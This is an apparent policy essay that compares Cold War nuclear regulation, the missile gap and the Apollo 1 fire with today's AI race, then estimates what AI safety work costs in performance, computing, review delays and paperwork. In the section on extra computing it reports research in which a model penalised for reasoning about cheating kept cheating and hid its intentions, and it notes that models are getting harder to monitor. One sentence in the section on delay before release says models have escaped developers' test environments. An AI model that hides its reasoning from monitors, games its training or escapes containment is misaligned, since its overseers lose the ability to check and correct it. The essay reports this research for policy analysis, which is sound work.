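Both sides of the 1956 argument could cite the accident as evidence. The containment worked, as the AEC's staff had said it would. But the cause was the kind of trivial detail that Brooks had warned about, and a prototype at a more remote site than the outskirts of Detroit might have revealed it.

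### Emergency cooling and the split of 1974

By the mid-1960s utilities were ordering water-cooled reactors several times larger than Fermi. If a core melted, the containment building might not hold it. Safety therefore depended on emergency cooling systems, which were supposed to flood the core if a large pipe broke.

In 1970 and 1971 engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small mock-up, and steam pressure drove most of the water out before it could cool anything. The tests showed that the AEC had been licensing large reactors based on calculations that nobody had properly tested, though the mock-up was too crude to prove that a real system would fail. At public hearings that began in January 1972 and lasted more than a year, some of the government's own reactor specialists testified to their doubts. The AEC had meanwhile been spending heavily on new breeder reactors, and critics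 argued that research on the safety of existing designs had suffered. The AEC tightened its cooling rules at the end of 1973.

Rivalry with the Soviet Union had little to do with this dispute. American manufacturers had plenty of orders, and an agency's plans for the next reactor conflicted with its duty to check the current ones. A dual mandate can weaken safety even without a race, because the same people divide money and experts between the two.

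On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in two. According to *Atomic Fission*, an official history of the split (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the rest before becoming part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC attributes its creation to widespread criticism of the AEC's conflict of interest. Another reason was that after the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon wanted an agency that could focus on licensing and do it faster.

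After the split, the people who licensed nuclear power no longer had to promote it or defend a reactor programme that their own agency was funding. But most of them had come from the AEC and kept its habits. The commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

Even after the reorganisation, regulators did not know which accidents to worry about. Two months after the NRC opened, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that damaged the cables of important safety systems. At Three Mile Island, a small valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Regulators had given small leaks much less attention than large pipe breaks, which had been the subject of years of argument.

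### The orders of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four orders on nuclear energy. In one of them he criticized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for protecting Americans from remote risks instead of "efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy", although Congress had taken the job of promotion away from the regulator in 1974.

The White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) gives the NRC 18 months to decide whether to approve a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. It also orders a reorganisation with staff cuts, though licensing teams may grow, and requires the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance within 18 months. The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes the focus of that revision as "balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear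 energy".

The order cuts the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires. Congress set that minimum in 1957, after the Atomic Energy Commission overrode the committee's doubts about the Fermi reactor.

Trump also told the NRC to reconsider its approach to radiation limits. The NRC assumes that every dose, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer, an assumption known as the linear no-threshold model. It also expects plants to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. The order dismisses the model as lacking a sound scientific basis. Scientists were already divided over the risk of small doses during the fallout debate of the 1950s, and the effect is hard to measure because cancer is so common. In 2021, the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the model.

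The orders mention both AI and foreign rivalry, but not with equal emphasis. Executive Order 14300 opens by promising freedom from dependence on unnamed "geopolitical rivals". Russia fits the description at least as well as China, since it has long sold enriched uranium to American power companies. The order then gives AI and quantum computing as its two examples of industries that need a lot of power. A companion order on the nuclear industry is more explicit and lists "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" among the country's challenges. It also complains that most reactors built worldwide since 2017 use designs from two foreign countries, evidently Russia and China.

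Race rhetoric is therefore part of the official case for changing nuclear regulation, but a smaller part than energy supply and dislike of slow regulators, which both predate the AI boom. In 2024, Congress had already told the NRC to ensure that its mission did not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. That law passed the Senate 88 to 2, and President Biden signed it.

### What had happened by late 2026

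The confirmed results are more modest than the targets. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the NRC, before the end of his term. That December the NRC finished its safety review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, a sodium-cooled fast reactor like Fermi. The review took about 18 months from the acceptance of the application and finished well ahead of its original schedule. During a lapse in government funding the NRC stopped normal operations but kept working on the order, according to a banner on the web page for Wellock and Boyle's history. In June 2026 *How Trump's Nuclear EO Has Transformed The NRC* (Clark, 2026) called the order the most sweeping reform of the agency in a generation. The final rules were due by 23 November 2026, but it is unclear how many were complete by then.

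Another of the orders let some reactors bypass the NRC. It asked the Department of Energy to approve at least three experimental reactors and have them running by 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of American independence, a date unrelated to how long safety tests take. *Safety meltdown*, an article in the left-wing newspaper People's World, which opposes the changes, suggests that the government loosened its rules for such reactors to meet the date. The department inherited the AEC's promotional work and now both supports these reactors and decides whether they are safe enough to run, a combination of roles that the 1974 law was meant to end.

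### Whether licensing was too slow

In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that the government is undermining nuclear safety for the sake of AI. The institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, which adapts their work, points out that nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years. That is a good argument against treating AI as an emergency that justifies hurrying, since a reactor that opens in 2037 can't supply a data centre that needs electricity in 2027.

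The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* also objects that the NRC must consult the departments of defence and energy about radiation limits, though both have reasons to want AI adopted quickly. The objection has some merit, but consulting a department does not oblige the NRC to agree with it. The dismissal of a commissioner probably threatens the NRC's independence more, because the remaining members know they could be dismissed too.

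The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* also accuses the government, less convincingly, of discarding safety thresholds that survived even the Cold War arms race. But the Atomic Energy Commission of the 1950s was not especially cautious, and many of the stricter rules came only after the public disputes of the 1970s and the accident at Three Mile Island.

Supporters of faster licensing also have a reasonable case. According to the White House order, the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were completed, but only two authorized since then have entered commercial operation. NuScale, which designed a small water-cooled reactor, says it spent about $500 million preparing its application, and it waited about six years for final certification. A body that only regulates will be blamed for an accident but not for the pollution from a coal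 plant that stays open because nobody built a reactor, so it has an incentive to keep asking for more studies.

However, the number of reactors is weak evidence that the NRC caused the decline. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1970s, construction costs rose sharply, and utilities cancelled many plants that already had permits. For the two recent reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, licensing took about four years and construction then took more than eleven. The NRC licensed a new reactor at the Fermi site in 2015, but the owner has not built it.

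A fixed deadline makes most sense for a design that the NRC has seen before, where a long review mainly repeats old work. For a new design, the experiments may take the longest, as they did in 1956, and a deadline for the regulator does not speed them up. If the results are not in after 18 months, the NRC can refuse the licence, or grant it and hope that later research will fill the gap. A regulator under orders to expand nuclear power will find it harder to refuse.

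## How Cold War races produced false alarms, accidents and new safety bodies

While the Atomic Energy Commission was licensing reactors before finishing its safety research, American intelligence agencies were trying to count Soviet missiles they could not see. From 1957 they expected that within a few years the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents. Politicians called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap". In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers, and the United States was ahead.

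### Counting missiles that nobody could see

The Soviet Union flew an ICBM successfully in August 1957, and that October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch shocked the public more than it shocked President Eisenhower. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, quote an aide who recalled that Eisenhower had worried about such a launch for years, mainly because of what it would reveal about Soviet missiles.

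The table gives successive American estimates of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have ready in mid-1961. Most of the figures come from Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of studies and declassified papers. The first estimate comes from an internal review by the analyst Howard Stoertz, which the CIA (1970) kept in its historical files. The Army and Navy figure for February 1960 comes from the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*.

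| Estimate issued | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | About 140 |
| August 1960 | CIA between the two military figures | About 200 | About 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Dissented, expecting more | No separate figure |
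| True number of launchers | 4 | | |

The number 500 was older than the missiles. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new long-range bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, worked out from the size of the factory how fast it could build more, and predicted a fleet of about 500. CIA economists then noticed from the tail numbers that the planes came in batches of five, not ten, which halved the rate of production. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, argues that after Sputnik the Air Force essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the 500. (Kaplan also dates the forecast a little later than Stoertz does, to the end of 1961 at the earliest.)

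A month after Sputnik, the Security Resources Panel, a group of outside experts led by Rowan Gaither, added to the alarm with a secret report to Eisenhower. *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957) dealt largely with the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, the core of the American nuclear force. The panel warned that by 1959 these bombers might be "almost completely vulnerable" to Soviet missiles (text reprinted by the Joint Committee on Defense Production, 1976). It wanted an extra $19 billion for weapons and $25 billion for civil defence over five years. Eisenhower resisted most of the shelter programme, but the report's main points soon reached the press.

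John F. Kennedy, then a senator, had warned of the missile gap since 1958 and made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. He may well have believed in it, because the Democrats who attacked Eisenhower over it had mostly heard the Air Force's numbers. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, briefed Kennedy that July, but even Dulles's figures were far too high. Kennedy won by about 113,000 votes out of nearly 69 million. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) counts the missile gap among the influences on the result, though almost any issue could have decided such a close election.

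### Why the mistake lasted four years

Soviet secrecy made the mistake possible. Foreigners could not travel in most of the country, and for most of the 1950s Western agencies had no spy with access to the missile programme. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only some of the places where missiles might be, so analysts decided that failing to find missiles was not evidence that there were none. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted the claim that June.

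American secrecy then kept the doubts from spreading. Eisenhower could not tell his critics in the Senate about the U-2. RAND, the think tank that advised the Air Force, stopped receiving the national estimates after 1958 and saw only the Air Force's numbers. Its strategists thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 missiles, but they did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

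Money also affected the estimates. A large Soviet missile force was the Air Force's best argument for more bombers and missiles, and Air Force analysts gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for the same budget and gave the lowest. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing Soviet tests. A committee under an Air Force colonel investigated the claim and found no evidence for it.

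Self-interest does not explain all the overestimates, because the CIA had no missiles to sell and its estimates were also many times too high. Stoertz blamed thin evidence and the seemingly reasonable assumption that the Soviets would deploy large numbers of the missile they kept testing. That missile was clumsy and needed huge launch facilities, so the Soviets had apparently decided in 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better one. British analysts with much the same raw intelligence came closer to the truth about ICBMs, which suggests that the Americans' assumptions caused much of the error.

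Guessing too high also carried little political risk. It wasted money, often somebody else's, while an official who guessed too low might have to answer for a successful attack. When Dulles presented a lower estimate in January 1960, senators questioned him until the evening about why the agencies had changed their "yardstick". Kennedy suffered no political damage for having been wrong. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no sign of a large Soviet missile programme, and the White House played down the remark.

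New evidence eventually settled the matter. The first successful flight of the CORONA spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev had been bluffing. By September the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

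### What survived the correction

By then the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for striking the Soviet Union, according to Bird and Bird. Kennedy had asked Congress for more missiles in the spring of 1961, before the final correction, and the country went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines armed with Polaris missiles. Some of this spending made war less likely, because missiles in underground silos or at sea can survive a first strike, which gives their owner less reason to fire early. But the Air Force accepted only some of the safety measures on offer. It agreed to disperse its bombers and keep some in the air, which justified a larger fleet, but resisted putting them in hardened shelters.

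The search for missiles also damaged diplomacy. Eisenhower had stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months, partly because he hoped for an arms control agreement, but he resumed them as the controversy grew. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later, ending Eisenhower's last chance to agree a nuclear test ban.

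The feared Soviet build-up did eventually happen, as Penkovskiy had warned it would. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Historians still disagree about how much the American build-up provoked the Soviet one.

### What the alarm built

In November 1957 Eisenhower moved his science advisers into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee, under James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Gaither panel had belonged to the committee's weaker predecessor, so the same network of scientists that helped spread the alarm later helped restrain the arms race. In 1958 the advisers studied whether a ban on nuclear tests could work and came to support one. Their work led to technical talks with Soviet scientists in Geneva and, after many setbacks, to the 1963 treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. The Cuban missile crisis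 and public fear of fallout contributed at least as much to the treaty. George Kistiakowsky, who succeeded Killian, also sat on the panel that concluded in September 1961 that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads.

The committee depended on the president's willingness to hear unwelcome advice. Richard Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, after some of its scientists publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner.

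The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), founded in February 1958 to protect the Pentagon from another surprise like Sputnik, worked mainly on military technology, but it also produced some of the tools for limiting the arms race. From 1959 its Vela project developed seismic instruments and satellites to detect nuclear explosions, which made it harder to cheat on a test ban.

NASA opened in October 1958 as a civilian agency. This was a kind of restraint, since it kept much of the space programme out of military hands and in public view. It did less for safety, because NASA built its spacecraft through contractors, flew them and judged their safety itself. For its first decade, no independent body continuously checked that judgement.

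### The fire in Apollo 1

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. On 27 January 1967 a fire killed the first Apollo crew, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, while they were rehearsing a countdown on the launch pad in Florida.

The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn violently. The fire, probably started by an electrical spark, lasted about 25 seconds. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, and because it opened inwards, the rising pressure held it shut. Rescuers needed nearly five minutes to open it. The first firefighters arrived after about nine minutes and the first doctors after about twelve, because nobody had classified the test as hazardous, according to the Senate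 Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968).

NASA had safety reasons for both the oxygen and the hatch. A mixture of gases would have been heavier and more complicated than pure oxygen, and it had its own dangers, such as giving the crew the bends if the cabin lost pressure. A quick-opening hatch might have opened by accident in space. NASA was already planning a faster hatch for later spacecraft, mainly to make spacewalks easier. Frank Borman, an astronaut who helped investigate the fire, thought that hatch would have saved the crew.

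There had been many warnings about the fire risk from oxygen. In 1964 Emmanuel Roth reported to NASA that even supposedly flameproof materials would burn in it. Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, wrote the same year that the danger was especially great on the launch pad. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, lists oxygen fires at three other facilities between 1964 and 1966. In September 1966 a General Electric executive warned Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft programme, about fires on the ground, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*. NASA had relied on removing anything that might start a fire, and six years of safe flights seemed to show that this worked.

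### Whether the schedule was to blame

The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* contains eleven findings, and none of them names schedule pressure. But several describe work that looks rushed:

- The spacecraft left the factory with 113 significant engineering changes still to make.
- NASA issued 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure on the evening before the test and four more pages that morning.
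- The list of conditions to meet before the test was neither complete nor signed.

The board held that the late revisions did not contribute to the accident. A senator asked the board's chairman, Floyd Thompson, why NASA had accepted an unfinished spacecraft. Thompson replied that the manager had judged it was time to ship "in order to keep things moving properly", according to the hearings in the U.S. Senate's *Apollo Accident*. Borman admitted at the same hearing that he badly wanted an American to land first, but said he had never known NASA to knowingly sacrifice crew safety to an operational need.

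The board was poorly placed to criticise NASA's priorities. Six of its eight members worked for NASA, including the head of reliability for Apollo. *Moonport* describes how members of Congress complained that the board had not analysed the management failures behind the fire. They also discovered that Samuel Phillips, the director of Apollo, had sent North American a severe review of its performance in December 1965 because the company had repeatedly failed to make the required progress. NASA had not told Congress about the review, and its officials at first claimed not to know of it.

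Pressure to meet dates probably helps explain the unfinished work and poor wiring. It explains the oxygen and the hatch less well. NASA had used pure oxygen since its first crewed flights, and engineers had weighed one danger against another and misjudged them. The Senate committee blamed overconfidence. A long run of successes can make a test look safe even without a deadline, but a deadline also discourages people from checking again.

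### A safety panel with limited powers

Congress responded in NASA's next budget law by creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. According to NASA, this was the first independent body to oversee the safety of its programmes continuously. The panel reviewed the safety studies and plans that NASA referred to it and advised on hazards, but it could not stop a launch. NASA also set up a flight safety office separate from the managers responsible for flights.

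In 2003 the board investigating the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* called the panel ineffective, and all nine members resigned, as Universe Today's *NASA Safety Panel Resigns* reports. The new panel had no current or former NASA employees and could set its own agenda, according to Flight International. It was still meeting in August 2026. Both panels had the same name and operated under the same law, which shows that an advisory body's legal basis does not guarantee its effectiveness or independence.

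### What the delay cost

NASA had planned the first crewed Apollo flight for February 1967, but it flew in October 1968, about 20 months late. In the meantime, engineers replaced flammable materials, built a hatch that opened quickly and arranged to use a less dangerous atmosphere on the launch pad. In May 1967, NASA estimated that Apollo would cost $472 million (about 2%) more than it had expected the year before, mostly because of the longer schedule.

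The United States still won the race despite the delay, landing Apollo 11 in July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline. The fire set the landing back by less than 20 months because the lunar module, the Saturn V rocket and the computers were not ready either, and Apollo Explorer notes that the pause gave them time to catch up. When one part of a project is already late, repairing another may add little or no delay.

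The Soviet Union also had an accident. On 23 April 1967 it launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, although every earlier test flight of the craft, all uncrewed, had gone badly. The spacecraft soon had trouble keeping its position. Komarov still brought it back into the atmosphere, but the parachutes failed and he died when it hit the ground.

Soviet engineers knew about many of the faults, but they worked in secret, under leaders who wanted a success in the fiftieth year of the revolution. (Historians doubt the popular story that Gagarin tried to stop the flight with a memo listing 203 faults.) The Soviet Union had no independent legislature to hold hearings and no free press to ask questions. Neither country had an outside safety panel to press for repairs before its accident. The difference between the two systems showed mostly afterwards, when NASA had to defend its repairs in public and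 the Soviet government did not.

Secrecy did not save the Soviets time. They flew no cosmonauts for 18 months after the crash, and their next crewed flight came two weeks after the first crewed Apollo. Their giant Moon rocket failed in both of its test launches in 1969. Since the Americans' main rival was also grounded, the Apollo delay is weak evidence of how much ground a country would lose in a long pause if its rival kept going.

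NASA continued to take risks after the fire. Its November 1967 schedule called for the third Saturn V to fly without a crew. The second Saturn V then had serious engine trouble, but in December 1968 the third launched three astronauts on Apollo 8, which flew around the Moon and returned safely. The lunar module was late, and American officials had reports that the Soviets might soon send cosmonauts around the Moon.

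### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new "arms races"* (2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl use the missile gap to warn that governments have raced against opponents who were further behind than those governments thought. Estimates of a rival's AI have some of the same weaknesses. Analysts in the 1950s inferred missiles from factory floor space, and analysts today can make a similar mistake if they infer a secret AI project from a country's chips and data centres. The people with the most alarming figures may again be selling something, and officials may again hear from only one of the interested parties.

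Some Cold War warnings about the Soviet Union were true. Its ICBM was real and flew before the American one. The United States set a useful precedent by paying for independent ways to check such warnings and by listening to the CIA, which had no stake in bomber spending. Government testing of Chinese open-weight models provides some of this independent checking, though it reveals little about unreleased models.

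In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre objects to the term "arms race." Scholars use it for rivals who push their military spending well above normal levels, and he argues that military AI does not fit this description. AI is also a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. But he still fears that armed forces will cut testing short to avoid falling behind. Apollo 1 illustrates that fear better than the missile gap does, because civilian engineers under pressure to meet a deadline shipped an unfinished spacecraft, planning to complete it later. A company with a release date can do the same with a model.

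Unlike the space race, the AI race includes competition between companies in the same country. Apollo and Soyuz were state programmes, so each government could stop its own flights after an accident, with no American company waiting to launch a rival crew. If one American AI company paused for 20 months, its domestic competitors could carry on.

Failures in space were also hard to miss. Governments could track missile tests by radar and count launch pads from satellite images, and even the Soviet government had to announce Komarov's death. An AI system can fail inside a company's network without anyone outside knowing, or have a dangerous ability that tests have not yet revealed. The Moon race also ended with the first landing, while a contest for AI customers may never end.

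## How much speed safety work costs

The Apollo 1 fire delayed NASA by about 20 months. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much safety work slows AI development, although the Regulation Sacrifice, the idea of giving up safety regulation to win the AI race, makes sense only if the slowdown is large.

Safety work can weaken a model, require more computing, delay its release, or take up staff time with compliance. Researchers have measured lost performance and extra computing on particular systems. The evidence on delay and compliance is mostly rough estimates and experience from other industries.

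### Lost performance

*SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a way to train models to be safe without making them worse at reasoning. It measures this part of the safety tax as the drop in a model's average reasoning score after safety training.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the trade-off between safety and performance to image classifiers, which became less accurate when researchers trained them to resist deliberately misleading pictures. In 2022 OpenAI used the term "alignment tax" for a similar loss in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Training on human feedback made InstructGPT worse at some reading and translation tests, and mixing in some of the original training text recovered much of the loss.

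More recent measurements on reasoning models look alarming. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took a small open model that already reasoned step by step and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe replies. They tried one set of replies with long reasoning before each reply (SafeChain) and another with a short stock thought and a refusal (DirectRefusal). They tested the model on difficult mathematics and science questions, and counted how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions.

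| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning score by seven points, and the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions. On another model, SafeChain lowered the science test score by eight points and did not reduce harmful answers.

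These results come from a crude method. Each round of safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, and a company preparing a frontier model would put in far more work. Much of the loss also seems avoidable. Huang and colleagues noticed that SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's science test score by only one point, and suspected that the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) followed up on this idea by rewriting safety examples to resemble the trained model's own output. Compared with ordinary training, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for DirectRefusal and 21.2% for another set of examples, while keeping the safety gains. The survey therefore seems to overstate the tax by defining it as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes.

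People outside the companies don't know how much ability a frontier model loses in safety training, because measuring the loss requires testing the same model before and after the training, and companies seldom release the earlier version. There are signs that safeguards make models less useful to some users. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the abilities of American models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. A security professional who uses the public version may get less help than those scores suggest.

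### Extra computing

Other safeguards work outside the model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are smaller AI models that monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples it generates from a written list of what is and is not allowed.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about one conversation in 260. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced both the computing overhead and the refusals. Anthropic first switched to a larger classifier that read each answer together with the question, which increased the overhead by half. It then used a classifier that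 needed less computing to screen every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total, to the larger classifier. This cut the overhead by a factor of 5.4.

The largest reduction in computing came from reusing calculations that the main model makes anyway. A "probe", a very simple classifier, checks the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful request. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system needs about 1% extra computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, or one in 2,000. The final system was also harder to break than the first version.

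Abiri reports that the price of running a model fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, which is an average drop of more than a fifth a month. At that rate, a 23.7% overhead delays a company by a little under four weeks, and a 1% overhead by about a day.

Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the classifiers cover only one group of dangers. Cyberattacks may be harder to screen for without blocking legitimate requests, because attackers and defenders often ask the same questions.

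Keeping a model's written reasoning readable for monitors also takes computing. Guan and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that models are generally easier to monitor when they think for longer. A developer could therefore replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it would use more computing in total. The researchers call this extra computing a "monitorability tax". Its size depends on the task and on which models the developer compares.

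Safety work can also require developers to give up an improvement. Baker and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, penalised a model during training for thinking about cheating. A little of this training helped, but with too much, the model kept cheating and hid its intentions. They concluded that developers may have to avoid training on a model's written reasoning, even when that would bring an immediate gain. The gains developers give up could grow, given the UK AISI's finding that models are becoming harder to monitor.

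### Delay before release

How much a delay matters depends partly on how far the United States is ahead of China. The research group Epoch AI, using an index that combines many benchmarks, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about six months behind overall, matching an American model from the previous December, and about four months behind on cyber tasks, matching one from February.

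The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the lead gone because K3 had caught up with models that had been the American frontier only weeks earlier. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, suggested a gap of three to five months. Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. But the British and American governments' testing offices jointly examined K3's cyber abilities and found them significantly below those of the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

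President Trump's June 2026 testing order allows the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The table shows how much of the lead each period would use up if every day of review delayed the release by a day.

| Estimate of the lead | Months | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnects, after Kimi K3 | 3–5 | 20–33% | 60–100% |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks | 4 | 25% | 75% |
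| CAISI, GLM-5.2 overall | 6 | 17% | 50% |
| Epoch AI, average for 2023–2025 | 7 | 14% | 43% |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 13% | 38% |

On these figures, Trump's worry about the 90-day version was reasonable, because a review that long could use up most or all of the lead if the lead is only three or four months. A 30-day review would leave most of the lead under every estimate in the table.

But the percentages are upper limits. Developers already spend weeks testing a finished model and preparing to sell it, and a government review during those weeks may not delay the release at all. The review causes the full 30-day delay only if the company would otherwise have released the model on the day the review began.

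Whether the delay grows with each release depends on what the company does during the review. Suppose an American developer finishes a model every four months, and a Chinese rival matches each one seven months after it would have come out without a review. The table shows how many months ahead the American model is at release.

| Review | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
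| None | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 30 days, work on the next model continues | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 days, work on the next model waits | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 90 days, work on the next model continues | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 90 days, work on the next model waits | 4 | 1 | 2 months behind |

If work continues during each review, the company loses one or three months in total, however many models it submits. If work stops, the delays add up, and with a 90-day review the company loses its lead by the third model. Real companies work on several models at once, so a review before release is much closer to the first case.

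Stopping research now sacrifices more progress than it used to. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The report estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Actually stopping Anthropic's research for a month would now lose about as much progress as stopping it for two months would have in that earlier period.

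A review before release does not stop research, because the company's own staff can use the new model while the government examines it. A rule that made companies wait before using a new model internally would slow research much more, since they would lose the tool that is speeding up their work. It would also offer more protection, because models have already escaped from their developers' test environments, and a review that begins shortly before release comes too late to prevent such escapes.

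Releasing American models later might even slow Chinese developers a little. If they train on those models' answers, as American officials say they do, they can't start until the models are available. Nobody has measured how much this delays them.

In 2026 the US government placed temporary export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and told OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to selected partners at first (Fortune, 2026). Moonshot's K3 appeared that July, months before analysts expected a Chinese model of its strength. The timing does not show that the restrictions let China catch up. They limited who could use the American models, not the companies' work on the next ones, and Moonshot had probably been working on K3 for some time.

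Chinese rules also affect the gap. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months in 2023 while regulators completed a security assessment, according to Abiri. The delay was twice as long as the review Trump rejected. Most later Chinese models passed within weeks, once companies knew what paperwork to submit.

### Staff and paperwork

Estimates of the cost of the European Union's AI Act vary widely. A 2021 study for the European Commission found that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for high-risk AI, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used figures from the same study to predict that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost a fifth. Some of the study's researchers replied that the think tank had applied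 the costs of high-risk systems to AI that the Act would hardly affect, and assumed that every company was starting from nothing. All these figures predate the final law and its rules for general-purpose models.

American laws on frontier models appear cheap to comply with for the companies they cover. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several AI models to estimate the work required by an early version of New York's RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year, roughly the work of one full-time employee. This is a weak method, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be a small expense for a company with annual revenue above $500 million.

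Broader rules cost more because they reach more companies. California's privacy agency first estimated that its planned rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. After narrowing the rules, it lowered the estimate to about $1.2 billion.

Fixed costs are hardest on small firms. According to Abiri, American developers spent roughly $100 million to train a model comparable to DeepSeek's R1. The €330,000 at the top of the Commission's range is well under 1% of that, but it could be a five-person start-up's entire budget for the year.

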